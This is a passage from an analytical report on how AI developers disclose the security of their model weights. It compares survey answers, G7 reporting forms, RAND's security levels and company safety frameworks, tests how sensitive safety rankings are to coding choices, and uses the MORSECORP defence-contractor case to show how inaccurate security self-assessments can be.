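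Question 6 covered vetting people at hiring or appointment. For each of the four groups listed, at least one of the two companies reported background checks by private investigators. Neither reported security clearances, but this proves little because only governments can grant them. The groups also overlap, so a company that checks "all staff" has already checked its key employees and any staff with access to weights, and ticking those groups as well adds no information.

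A check at hiring can't reveal what an employee will decide to do three years later. Question 6 also doesn't mention contractors' employees, although a contractor's worker gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model and shared it in 2026.

Zhipu's yes to question 8 is a bold claim, because "all changes" includes even an urgent one-line fix. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, a set of recommendations from an industry body of AI developers, favours requiring two people to act together on security-critical tasks because this reduces both sabotage and honest mistakes. But copying a model's weights doesn't change the system, so Zhipu's answer could be true even if a single employee could copy them without asking anyone.

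### The boxes on the G7 form

The OECD asks about weights directly in version 2 of the G7 form. In question 11C, a company can tick that it stores weights, datasets and algorithms in "secure, access-controlled environments", limits access by role or need, logs access, and requires confidentiality agreements. Question 11D covers vetting, monitoring for suspicious activity by staff, training, and procedures for responding to insider risks.

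These boxes are easy to tick honestly. The OECD does not define "secure", and any developer that requires a login has some kind of access control. The vetting box covers "pre-employment screening or role-sensitive vetting", so a company can tick it whether it only confirms applicants' degrees or investigates the finances of everyone who handles weights. Confidentiality agreements may help a company sue someone who steals its weights, but they don't stop anyone from copying the files.

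The number of people who can reach the weights would be more informative, but neither the OECD nor the institute asks for it. A developer with 20 such people and one with 2,000 could both tick the box for limiting access. Experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed about how small the number needs to be. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless it falls to roughly the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. As a partial solution, RAND suggests letting more people use the weights through software that makes copying them difficult. A good question would therefore distinguish people who can run a model from people who can copy it.

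RAND considers it critical to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other protections depend on it. For example, a company can't log access to a copy it has forgotten about.

### Five levels of security

In its 2024 report, RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5. It defines each level by the attacker that a system can probably withstand, and gives an example of a system at each level with a list of measures.

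| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures in RAND's example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try targets at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic training for new staff |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making an opportunistic or moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Insider threat programme, software that hinders copying, two independent layers of security |
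| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND's security levels first address insider threats at SL3. A company could therefore truthfully claim SL2 and still be defenceless against a disgruntled engineer. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2.

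RAND based the levels on expert judgement. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, 14 of them from leading AI companies, and revised the lists of measures after several rounds of comments. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about almost everything at the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

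Later work has mostly extended the levels. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an effort to write a standard for SL5 that covers computer systems, buildings, insiders and suppliers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version, published in May. It concentrates on requirements that a company must plan years in advance, such as constructing facilities and buying hardware, so anyone who claims SL5 in late 2026 should be able to say when construction began.

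In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed five security levels for research methods, parallel to those for model weights. They mainly recommend dividing knowledge so that few people know a complete method. As with weights, specific controls against insiders begin at level 3. The recorder in OpenAI's conference room put this kind of secret at risk, and even perfect answers to questions about model weights would not have revealed that risk.

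### What the best answers would establish

The table matches items from the two questionnaires to the nearest measures in RAND's examples, though some of the matches are loose. "FLI" stands for the institute's 2024 survey and "G7" for version 2 of the OECD's form.

| Questionnaire item | Nearest measure in RAND's examples | Where it first appears |
|---|---|---|
| Multifactor login (FLI 9, G7 11B) | Multifactor login | SL1 |
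| Password managers (FLI 9) | Good password practice | SL1 |
| Update monitoring (FLI 9) | Update management and monitoring | SL1, with greater frequency at SL2 and SL3 |
| Staff training (FLI 9, G7 11D) | Training for new staff, then periodic training for everyone | SL1, then SL2 |
| Logging access to AI assets (G7 11C) | Access log, then a log of all sensitive interactions | SL1, then SL2 |
| Encryption (G7 11B) | Best-effort encryption, then managed keys | SL1, then SL2 |
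| Physical security keys (FLI 9) | Security keys for sensitive access to weights | SL2 |
| Guards, cameras and key cards (FLI 7) | Office security | SL2 |
| Approval by more than one person (FLI 8) | The same, for access to weights | SL3 |
| Vetting and monitoring of staff (FLI 6, G7 11D) | Insider threat programme | SL3 |
| Trusted execution environments (G7 11C) | Confidential computing, which protects weights while a model runs | SL4 |
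| Security clearances (FLI 6) | Protection equal to that for top-secret material | SL5 |

A single SL4 measure isn't enough for a company to reach SL4. The levels are cumulative, and RAND warns that extra effort against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere.

A developer that gave the best possible answer to every item in the table could have good protection against criminals or very little. Readers would know that it claims most of the basics and a few advanced measures. They would not know whether it meets even SL2, because neither form covers whether weights are ever stored on laptops or whether the company tracks copies across its network. For SL3, they would also need to know about software that hinders copying, independent layers of security and regular searches for unauthorised devices.

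Answers that admit a missing measure are more informative. Both companies said they lacked mandatory software to check updates for all staff, and x.AI said it lacked multifactor login on all platforms. RAND includes versions of both measures at SL1. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that neither company had everything in RAND's example of a system that stops amateurs.

The strict wording may again explain some of the "no" answers. RAND also stresses that its lists are not a standard, so a company may reach the same goal by other means. Still, it would be odd for a company to have strong defences against foreign intelligence agencies but no reliable way to tell whether its staff install updates.

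### What developers write about their weights

The first round of G7 reporting produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the long question that covers weights and insiders only by pointing to sections of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. This avoids repetition, but a company can edit its website at any time, so a reader who follows the pointer a year later may find something different from what Anthropic declared accurate in April 2025.

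OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives more detail about testing. The company restricts access to the secure environments where it tests unreleased models, and it logs and monitors activity there. The report also names SpecterOps, an outside firm that simulates attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems.

OpenAI has been less specific elsewhere. In a statement for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) reported "significant investments" in protecting assets, including unreleased weights, from hackers and insiders. In a document on its security for partner countries, OpenAI promises "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its models. That phrase could mean reading every log once a week, or only ordinary supervision by a manager.

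Developers also describe weight security in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks from their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies as of December 2025. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Eleven of the frameworks address weight security. None of the passages METR quotes on the subject states that a company has reached a particular RAND level, though several come close to saying so.

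In May 2025, Anthropic reported meeting a security standard under a version of its framework that it has since replaced. That standard is roughly equivalent to RAND's SL3 and covers criminals and insiders, but not state programmes that specifically target the company.

Microsoft's wording is also close to SL3. The company promises protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", but only for models it rates as high-risk. It says security practices for critical-risk models need further work.

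x.AI makes the boldest claim about the present. Its framework says its security is sufficient to prevent "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. An employee who wants to sell the weights is a motivated non-state actor, so the claim appears to include insiders. In 2024 the same company had reported no security staff and none of the five controls in question 9. A rich company that hires quickly could improve that much by the end of 2025, but the claim doesn't mention any test or outside assessor.

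Google DeepMind recommends security level 2 for future models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, level 3 for those that greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for those that could automate such research. But it adds that the whole field would have to adopt level 4.

Google DeepMind's security levels are only "generally aligned" with RAND's, which a footnote says means aligned with RAND's goals and principles, not its concrete measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls this qualifier vague, though it praises Google DeepMind for explaining its choice of levels. Readers can't check whether a goal is met without knowing which measures are meant to achieve it, even if, as Google DeepMind reasonably argues, those measures will change as research advances.

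The level numbers can also be misleading. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, has four levels of its own, and its level 2 should make it highly unlikely that even a state-sponsored organisation could obtain the weights, whereas RAND's SL2 stops only opportunistic professionals. G42 and Google DeepMind therefore promise very different things by "level 2".

### Which statements could be proved false

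A simple way to sort such statements is by what an auditor or former employee would have to find to disprove each one.

| Statement | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|
| Amazon: engineers must use hardware security tokens to work with model data | One engineer who gets in without a token |
| Anthropic: all staff receive security training when hired and every year | Training records with gaps |
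| OpenAI: SpecterOps simulates attacks on its systems | A denial from SpecterOps |
| x.AI: its security can stop a motivated non-state actor | A theft by such an actor, or a realistic test in which the testers reach the weights |
| Microsoft: high-risk models have protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders | Several successful tests or thefts, since one could be the exception |
| OpenAI: it has made "significant investments" in safeguards | Nothing, unless OpenAI defines "significant" |

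Meta's framework has another kind of escape clause. For its most dangerous models, Meta promises to prevent theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". If someone stole the weights, Meta could argue that better protection would have cost too much.

Readers mostly want to know whether a thief could steal the weights, but the statements that are easiest to check usually concern a single control. Amazon's engineers may all use tokens while the weights remain exposed in some other way. x.AI addresses the more important question of whether a theft would succeed, but outsiders can hardly test its answer without the company's help. A useful statement would name both the attacker and the test that supports the claim.

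Specific statements are also riskier to invent, because employees can recognize a false one. An Amazon engineer who logs in without a token knows at once that the company's description is wrong, while no OpenAI employee could tell so readily that a claim of "significant investments" was false.

### Publishing answers without helping thieves

The institute published the two companies' answers on login controls within months of receiving them. Customers and anyone planning a theft could both read that x.AI didn't enforce multifactor login for everyone. The answers most useful to customers are often also the most useful to attackers, because both usually learn more from a no than from a yes.

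RAND accepts that companies hold security information they can't responsibly share with outsiders. Its SL4 measures include deciding which details of the weight security system are sensitive. Anthropic made a similar judgement when it removed parts of its public security roadmap. This is a reason to give full answers in confidence to someone both the company and the public can trust, such as a government inspector or an independent auditor.

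RAND also gives the main argument against leaving security entirely to the companies. If a security team misjudges the danger, people far outside the company may suffer, so outsiders need some understanding of how much security its measures actually provide. California's legislators have taken a similar view and now require large developers there to publish how they approach securing unreleased weights.

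The existence, scope and date of a test are probably the safest facts to publish. The Frontier Model Forum comes close to this position when it recommends that developers demonstrate good practice through independent audits, such as SOC 3, which produces an auditor's report that companies can show to the public. Its recommendations draw on what developers publish and on talks with their security experts, so they likely reflect an understanding of the risk. OpenAI has named both SpecterOps and Cathedral as its testers, so it evidently sees little danger in doing so.

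The date of a test reveals little, although a very old one suggests that nobody has tested the newest systems. Scope is more sensitive, because a list of every system the testers attacked also shows which ones they didn't. A company could instead state whether the test covered all systems that hold unreleased weights, but answering no would still reveal a gap. It could reasonably give that answer in confidence and publish it once testers had examined the remaining systems.

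Confidential answers also have a drawback, because the public must rely on the judgement of whoever reads them. The reader needs enough expertise to recognise a bad answer and enough independence to report it.

As a possible compromise, a named assessor could state that the systems holding a particular model's weights met level SL3 on RAND's scale on a given date, and keep the list of measures private. Publishing a lower level would reveal some weakness, but a state agency would learn little from an SL2 result, because RAND had already said publicly in 2024 that no developer could reliably stop such an agency's top-priority operations.

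## Comparing answers across companies

A customer assessing one developer can read the whole form and judge it, but a campaign group with forms from several developers usually wants a ranking. Whoever produces the ranking must decide how to code each answer, how to treat blanks, how much weight to give each question, who grades the answers and how to combine the grades. Any of these decisions can change the order of the companies even if their security stays the same.

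### From answers to grades

Coding answers means putting them in a form that graders can compare. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute condensed survey answers into grading sheets with one column per company. x.AI's reply about going to "various random meetings" became "Safety advisor Dan Hendrycks attends various meetings to oversee developments", which makes a casual habit sound like a procedure.

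The institute also coloured some cells to mark the best and worst companies before sending the sheets to its seven reviewers. It told them to grade on an absolute scale, but the colours encouraged them to compare the companies with each other.

The reviewers decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. They gave every company a letter grade in each of six domains, on a scale from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the domains:

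$$\text{overall score} = \frac{\bar{g}_1 + \bar{g}_2 + \dots + \bar{g}_6}{6}$$

Here $\bar{g}_1$ is the reviewers' average grade in the first domain, and so on. The Future of Life Institute states this rule in its 2026 index, and the published 2024 scores match it to within 0.02.

Averaging the domains equally gives the indicators unequal influence. In 2026 three domains have four indicators each, and one has ten. If a reviewer weights the indicators within a domain evenly, each indicator makes up 1/24 of the overall grade in a four-indicator domain and 1/60 in the ten-indicator domain. The influence of a new security indicator would therefore depend on which domain the institute put it in.

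None of the 42 indicators in 2024 was specifically about security, although one was about carbon offsets. One security answer did appear in the grading sheets. Zhipu AI said that it tells the government about breaches, and the institute filed this under transparency. The reviewers also received the completed forms and could use anything in them, so x.AI's answer of zero for security staff may have lowered its governance grade. Outsiders can't tell, because the institute published only average grades.

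The July 2025 edition of the survey no longer had a cybersecurity page. The institute can't assess spending on protecting model weights, and it says in its 2026 report that it also can't verify individual companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from a 2026 grade about whether someone could steal a company's weights.

### Who replied, and what silence cost

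Two of six companies filled in the 2024 survey, three sent links to published material, and OpenAI declined to take part. Five of nine companies returned the 2026 survey.

| Company | 2024 survey | 2024 rank | 2026 survey | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sent links | 1 | Returned | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | Sent links | 2 | Returned | 3 |
| OpenAI | Declined | 3 | Returned | 2 |
| Zhipu AI / Z.ai | Filled in | 4 | Returned | 5 |
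| x.AI | Filled in | 5 | No reply | 7 |
| Meta | Sent links | 6 | Returned | 4 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not in the index | – | No reply | 6 |
| DeepSeek | Not in the index | – | No reply | 8 |
| Mistral | Not in the index | – | No reply | 9 |

In 2024, the two companies that answered ranked fourth and fifth out of six by grade. In 2026, the five that answered took the top five places, reversing the earlier pattern in which the better-graded companies had not answered. The forms also differed, and leading developers may find it easier to answer questions about whistleblowing than about penetration tests.

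In 2024 the institute penalized companies that did not engage by lowering their transparency grade, but its report is inconsistent about how much. The deduction is one "grade step" in the main text, which is 0.3 or 0.4 on this scale (from a B+ to a B, for example), and one "grade point" in the grading sheet, which is 1.0.

It's also unclear which companies lost marks. The grading sheet describes the deduction as a penalty for companies that "refused to send back our survey", which could mean only OpenAI. But the same sheet lists the three companies that sent links as "not engaged with targeted questions", so all four probably lost marks.

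If the reviewers did deduct points from Anthropic's transparency score, which company led that domain before the deduction depends on its size. The published scores were 2.23 for x.AI, 2.17 for Zhipu and 1.63 for Anthropic. Adding back a step of 0.3 gives Anthropic 1.93, which is still third. Adding back a full point gives it 2.63, the highest of the six companies, so in that case the deduction alone put it behind x.AI and Zhipu.

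The overall ranking was much less sensitive, because the transparency domain makes up only a sixth of the score. Not answering lowered a company's overall score by about 0.05 points if the deduction was a step and 0.17 if it was a full point. Without the deduction, Meta (0.65) might have overtaken x.AI (0.75), but only if the deduction was a full point and the reviewers had given Meta an average of at least 0.6 for transparency.

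The institute planned a bonus for the two smaller firms and then dropped it. This bonus has the same problem with units, because the institute describes it as a third of a "grade step" in one place and a third of a point in another. The institute says dropping the bonus did not change the ranking. A third of a point on every grade would have raised Zhipu from 1.11 to 1.44, above OpenAI's 1.32, so either the bonus was smaller or the statement is wrong.

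### Sixteen items, four rankings

Questions 2, 8, 9 and 11 of the 2024 form contain 16 yes-or-no items: five certificates and reports, approval of system changes, five controls for staff, and five frameworks or levels. The institute did not add up the answers, but doing so is a convenient way to test how much the ranking depends on the method. Zhipu answered yes to four items (ISO 27001, approval by more than one person, multifactor login and training) and x.AI to none. The other four companies left all 16 blank.

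The simplest way to handle missing answers is to leave out companies that did not answer. Another is to count every blank as a no. A third is to fill the blanks from public documents of the time. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient source for this because it collects what companies had published about protecting their weights by the end of 2024.

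They found that Anthropic was implementing two-party controls, a secure software development framework and SLSA, the open-source software-building scheme from question 11. OpenAI had described secure research environments and a service for managing access to its weights, and Google had described access controls, but none of these measures is among the 16 items. Meta had only stated intentions.

A strict coder would give Anthropic no yeses for this, because "implementing" does not mean "implemented", no SLSA level appears in the summary, and the two-party controls may not cover all changes, which question 8 requires. A lenient coder would give it three yeses, for two-party approval, the development framework and the lower SLSA level. That coder might also give Google DeepMind a yes for ISO 27001, because its letter to the institute mentioned ISO standards.

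| Company | Blanks left out | Blanks as zero | Blanks filled, strict | Blanks filled, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | 4 (1st) | 4 (1st) | 4 (1st) | 4 (1st) |
| Anthropic | Unranked | 0 (joint 2nd) | 0 (joint 2nd) | 3 (2nd) |
| Google DeepMind | Unranked | 0 (joint 2nd) | 0 (joint 2nd) | 1 (3rd) |
| OpenAI | Unranked | 0 (joint 2nd) | 0 (joint 2nd) | 0 (joint 4th) |
| Meta | Unranked | 0 (joint 2nd) | 0 (joint 2nd) | 0 (joint 4th) |
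| x.AI | 0 (2nd) | 0 (joint 2nd) | 0 (joint 2nd) | 0 (joint 4th) |

Zhipu comes first every time, but this result is not robust. If the coder also ticked the higher SLSA level for Anthropic, the two would tie. Wang and colleagues were looking for evidence about weights and had no reason to list every certificate, so a proper search for certificates would probably raise the totals of companies that sell to businesses. ISO 27001 and the three SOC items alone would be enough to match Zhipu's score.

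The comparison also depends on how the answers are weighted. If every item counts equally, Zhipu scores 25% and Anthropic, on the lenient coding, scores 19%. If each of the four questions counts equally, the scores are 40% and 35%, because approval of changes is a question by itself and so counts as much as all five certificates together. If the framework items count double, Anthropic leads Zhipu by five points to four.

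It is more honest to treat blanks as unknown. If a company's answers are accurate, and it answered yes to $y$ items and left $m$ blank, its true total is between $y$ and $y + m$. Zhipu has exactly 4 and x.AI exactly 0, while each of the others could have anything from 0 to 16. Zhipu could therefore rank anywhere from first to fifth, and x.AI anywhere from second to sixth. The only order the forms establish is that Zhipu reported more of these controls than x.AI did.

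### Why candour can be punished

x.AI answered all 16 items, and in none of the four rankings does it finish ahead of a company that answered nothing. When blanks count as zero, it ties with OpenAI, which refused to take part. When the ranking leaves out silent companies, x.AI comes last, and it could have avoided that by staying silent too.

Leaving out individual blank answers is even worse than leaving out whole companies. Suppose a company's score is its share of yeses among the items it answered. Zhipu answered yes to 4 of 16 items, so it scores 25%. If it had left its 12 noes blank, it would have scored 4 out of 4, or 100%, without improving its security.

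Counting blanks as zero stops companies from raising their scores by skipping questions. But a no then scores the same as a blank, and journalists can quote a no, so companies still have a reason to leave the answer blank. Filling the gaps from public documents favours companies with large communications departments, since a small developer may have good controls that it hasn't described publicly.

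The institute's deduction works in the right direction but is small. Silence cost between 0.05 and 0.17 points on a scale that runs to 4.3, while x.AI's candour left a public record that it had no security staff and no mandatory multifactor login. A company in a similar position might well prefer the deduction. (That may not be why x.AI stopped replying in 2026, since the form no longer covered cybersecurity.)

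A fairer table would have one column for how many items a company answered and another for how many controls it reported having in place. x.AI would have 16 answered and 0 in place, while OpenAI would have 0 answered and an unknown number in place. Readers could then see that x.AI had been open about a weakness and that OpenAI's controls were unknown. Few organisations present results this way, probably because a ranking makes a better headline.

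### Sixteen answers from one respondent

Four yeses against none is also weaker evidence of a difference than it seems. If four yeses fell at random among the two companies' 32 answers, all four would go to the same company about one time in ten. That calculation assumes the answers are 32 separate pieces of evidence, but the forms contain far fewer.

Some items overlap by design. Three of the 16 are kinds of SOC report, two are tiers of one NIST framework, and two are levels of SLSA. One auditor's work could therefore produce several yes answers, and a company unfamiliar with SLSA will answer no to both SLSA items.

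A company's answers also overlap because the respondent's habits affect all of them. Someone who reads "all" strictly or rounds up to impress will do so throughout the form. x.AI's 16 identical answers may accurately describe a young company with little security, or the respondent may not have checked each item.

Some agreement between answers is welcome, because a company with good security should have many controls. The harmful kind is agreement that would remain among companies with *equally* good security, because it comes from the respondent and not from the controls. If $\rho$ is the average correlation of that kind between two answers, then $n$ answers are worth roughly

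$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nobody has measured $\rho$ for AI developers. With a value of 0.2, the 16 answers are worth four independent ones, and with 0.5 they are worth fewer than two. Adding 50 more questions for the same respondent would hardly help in the second case, because the total can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is two.

Having different people answer different items would help more. The institute could have sent the items on offices to whoever runs the buildings, those on logins to the IT department, and those on certificates to the legal team. Comparing answers from different pages also helps, as Zhipu's two descriptions of its 50 security staff show. One answer that an outsider has checked, such as a certificate number, is stronger evidence than several unchecked ones because the respondent's habits can't affect it.

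### The OECD's analysis of the G7 reports

The OECD avoids most of these problems by not ranking organisations. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) uses the first reports under the G7 framework to describe how 20 of them identify and manage risks, govern themselves, label AI-generated content and research safety. Perset and Fialho Esposito call their findings preliminary.

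The OECD's (2025) findings on security are favourable and general. It reports that leading developers are taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. Many organisations are developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and AI tools that help people understand how a model behaves.

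"Many" of the 20 organizations could mean eight or eighteen. Even an exact count would be hard to interpret, because the group includes telecommunications companies, consultancies and educational institutions as well as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A university that reports no protection for model weights, for example, may not have any weights worth stealing.

A more serious problem is inferring what organisations do from what they report. The claim "Developers are taking significant steps" rests on voluntary reports, which the OECD checks for completeness but not for truth. A reader of the announcement could easily take the claim for the result of an inspection. "Developers report significant steps" would be an accurate summary.

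Organisations also chose whether to take part, and those with something good to report had more reason to. The number of reports depends on when they were counted. The OECD first published reports from 19 organisations, and the 2025 analysis covers 20. However, the OECD counts 25 in the first round on its page about the framework, and says there that the 2025 analysis covered all 25. The later reports may have changed little, but a percentage based on 20 reports is not quite the same as one based on 25.

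Describing answers without scoring them protects candour, because an organisation can admit that its insider threat programme is unfinished without falling in a ranking. The drawback is that a customer choosing between two developers has to read their reports side by side.

Participants wanted answers that were easier to compare. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* reports that they suggested structured response options and drop-down menus, and that they said the reporting had helped them with benchmarking. Version 2 of the framework came out in May 2026 with lists of boxes to tick, but the OECD's page on it still refers readers to the 2025 report for analysis. A later report based on the new form could at least give a number where the 2025 report says "many", although that number might make companies look better than they are because the boxes are easy to tick.

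### Scoring companies on their White House promises

Wang and colleagues scored companies using the companies' own public documents rather than a questionnaire. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, one of which was to protect unreleased model weights. The researchers split the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had kept that part of the promise, and 0 otherwise.

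They searched by hand and with an AI search tool, and ignored leaks and press reports so that each company controlled its own score. They didn't ask the companies any questions, so no company could lower its score by refusing to answer. OpenAI, which had declined the institute's survey, came first with 83%. Meta, which came last in the institute's 2024 index with an F, scored 67% here and tied for fifth. The two projects measure different things, and anyone who quotes only one ranking should mention this difference.

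The average across all 30 indicators was 53%. Weight security did far worse, and 11 companies scored nothing on it.

| Company | Protects weights | Insider threat programme | Limits access to weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
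| Meta | No | No | No | 0% |

A "No" here means that Wang and colleagues did not find sufficient public evidence. Google could have had an insider threat programme in 2024 despite its "No". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may keep such details private for security reasons, and that most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish anything. The scores measure documented compliance, which may differ a good deal from actual compliance.

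Two of the researchers scored every company on every indicator independently, and they agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial. But two people who each said yes at random 53% of the time would agree on about half the scores. The actual agreement is about halfway between that and perfection:

$$\frac{0.756 - 0.502}{1 - 0.502} \approx 0.51$$

This is a rough estimate, because the 53% comes from the final scores and not from the two researchers' first attempts. The whole team settled the 117 disagreements by discussion. One indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, which is the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, so the order at the top could easily have been reversed.

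The access column shows how hard it is to code answers consistently. Anthropic lost the point because its policy discussed access management without mentioning weights. Google received the point for limiting access to staff with a business need, and Microsoft received it for controlling access to its "AI technology". Neither explanation mentions weights. The underlying documents may be more specific, but if they aren't, a consistent coder would either give Anthropic full marks or leave Google with no points.

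Here too, a company can score on several indicators for one fact. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts both as sharing information with other companies and as belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. The forum's six members averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The two indicators can explain at most 7 of those 33 percentage points, so most of the gap has other causes.

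Wang and colleagues also gave companies full marks for some promises that did not apply to them. Companies that make no audio or images received full marks for watermarking, which earned Anthropic four of its 24 points. Palantir, a data analysis company, received full marks for weight security because the researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models.

At least, it did in the detailed tables. In the introduction, Palantir is among the companies with 0%, and the average for weight security is 17%. In the results section the average is 23%. The other 15 companies have the same scores in both places, so Palantir accounts for the whole difference:

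| Treatment of Palantir | Average for weight security |
|---|---|
| Counts as 0% | 16.7% |
| Left out | 17.8% |
| Counts as 100% | 22.9% |

Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model and gave Meta a zero, although anyone could download the weights of its flagship, Llama 3.3. Meta presumably had unreleased models that needed protection, so the low score may still be fair. But Palantir got full marks because it had no frontier weights to guard, and the weights Meta was scored on didn't need guarding either.

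## How self-assessments compare with audits and breach records

A ranking based on questionnaire answers reflects the mistakes in those answers, however it handles blanks and weights. We don't know how large those mistakes are for AI developers, because hardly anyone has compared a completed questionnaire with what an inspector would find. American defence contractors and buyers of cyber insurance have answered similar questions for years, and assessors, prosecutors and insurance brokers have compared some of their answers with other evidence.

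An inspection can establish whether a company has the controls it reports. Even an accurate answer may not predict break-ins, because companies with a control may suffer as many as companies without it. Checking this requires records of break-ins.

### How defence contractors score themselves

Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified American military information, such as technical drawings, must follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the US standards agency. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each requirement it has not met, depending on how much harm the gap could do:

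$$\text{score} = 110 - 5a - 3b - c$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of unmet requirements worth five, three and one points. The possible deductions add up to 313 points, so the lowest score is −203. A half-finished measure almost always counts as unmet.

Along with their total score, contractors state which security plan the score refers to, which parts of the company the plan covers, when the assessment took place, and when they expect to reach 110 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). Most of the forms sent to AI developers don't make the scope and date clear. A low score is also easier to admit when a contractor can say when it expects to fix the problem.

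The Department of Defense distinguishes three kinds of assessment and attaches a level of confidence to each.

| Assessment | Who carries it out | What they examine | Confidence in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The contractor | Its own security plan | Low |
| Medium | Trained department staff | The plan's account of how the contractor meets each requirement | Medium |
| High | Department staff, on site or remotely | The plan and the measures themselves | High |

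The consultancy ITG explains that self-scores get the lowest label because the contractor produces them itself. The labels are the department's judgement of each method, not measured error rates. A trained official's review of a contractor's paperwork gets only "medium", since nobody can tell from a plan whether staff follow it. On this scale, the AI developers' answers would rate "low".

### A score of 104 and a score of −142

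The public rarely sees both a company's self-score and an outsider's score for it. MORSECORP, an Army and Air Force contractor, is an exception. It reported a score of 104 in January 2021, and in July 2022 an outside consultant told it that its score was −142, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. MORSECORP accepted both facts in 2025, when it settled a case over false claims for government money.

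A score of 104 means that between two and six requirements are unmet. The consultant found that the company had failed to implement 78% of the requirements, or about 86, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* (2025). If the unmet requirements had been a random selection, the score would have been about −134. The actual score was slightly lower, so the gaps were not confined to minor items.

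The two scores were probably not both right when they were made. Security can decay in the 18 months between them, but the company would have had to abandon some 80 measures in that time. It also admitted that it had not fully implemented the requirements at any point from January 2018 to February 2023. The consultant may have been strict, since consultants who hope to sell repairs have reason to be, but strictness might explain only some of the 246 points and probably not most of them.

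The Justice Department does not explain how MORSECORP arrived at its score of 104. A self-assessment is supposed to review the company's security plan, but for three years MORSECORP had no consolidated plan for each of its systems. According to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program*, that period ended on 21 January 2021, the day the company submitted its score, so whoever completed the assessment had at best a brand-new plan to review.

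MORSECORP's delay in correcting its score is more damaging than the original error. The 104 might have been an honest mistake, but the company knew better after the consultant's warning in July 2022. It still left the score in the government's system for 11 months and corrected it only in June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena. A one-off survey can't catch this kind of delay because nobody asks the respondent again.

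The case became public because a whistleblower sued, so it isn't evidence of how far off the average contractor's score is. It shows that a self-score can be wrong by more than three quarters of the scoring range, even when the form defines every requirement and a government contract depends on compliance. The announcement mentions no data theft, so the case is evidence only about the accuracy of self-scores.

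### Outside certification, and why the Pentagon paused it

The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020) introduced both the scored assessments and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to better protect unclassified information throughout the department's supply chain. The department cited an estimate that malicious cyber activity had cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. Under the final rule, the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), certification is meant to verify that contractors have implemented the required measures, whereas the older system relied mostly on contractors' own statements.

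Private firms were to carry out most of the outside assessments. A Pentagon centre assesses those firms before they may assess anybody else, according to DCMA's *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*. The allegations against Delve's auditors show why this check is useful.

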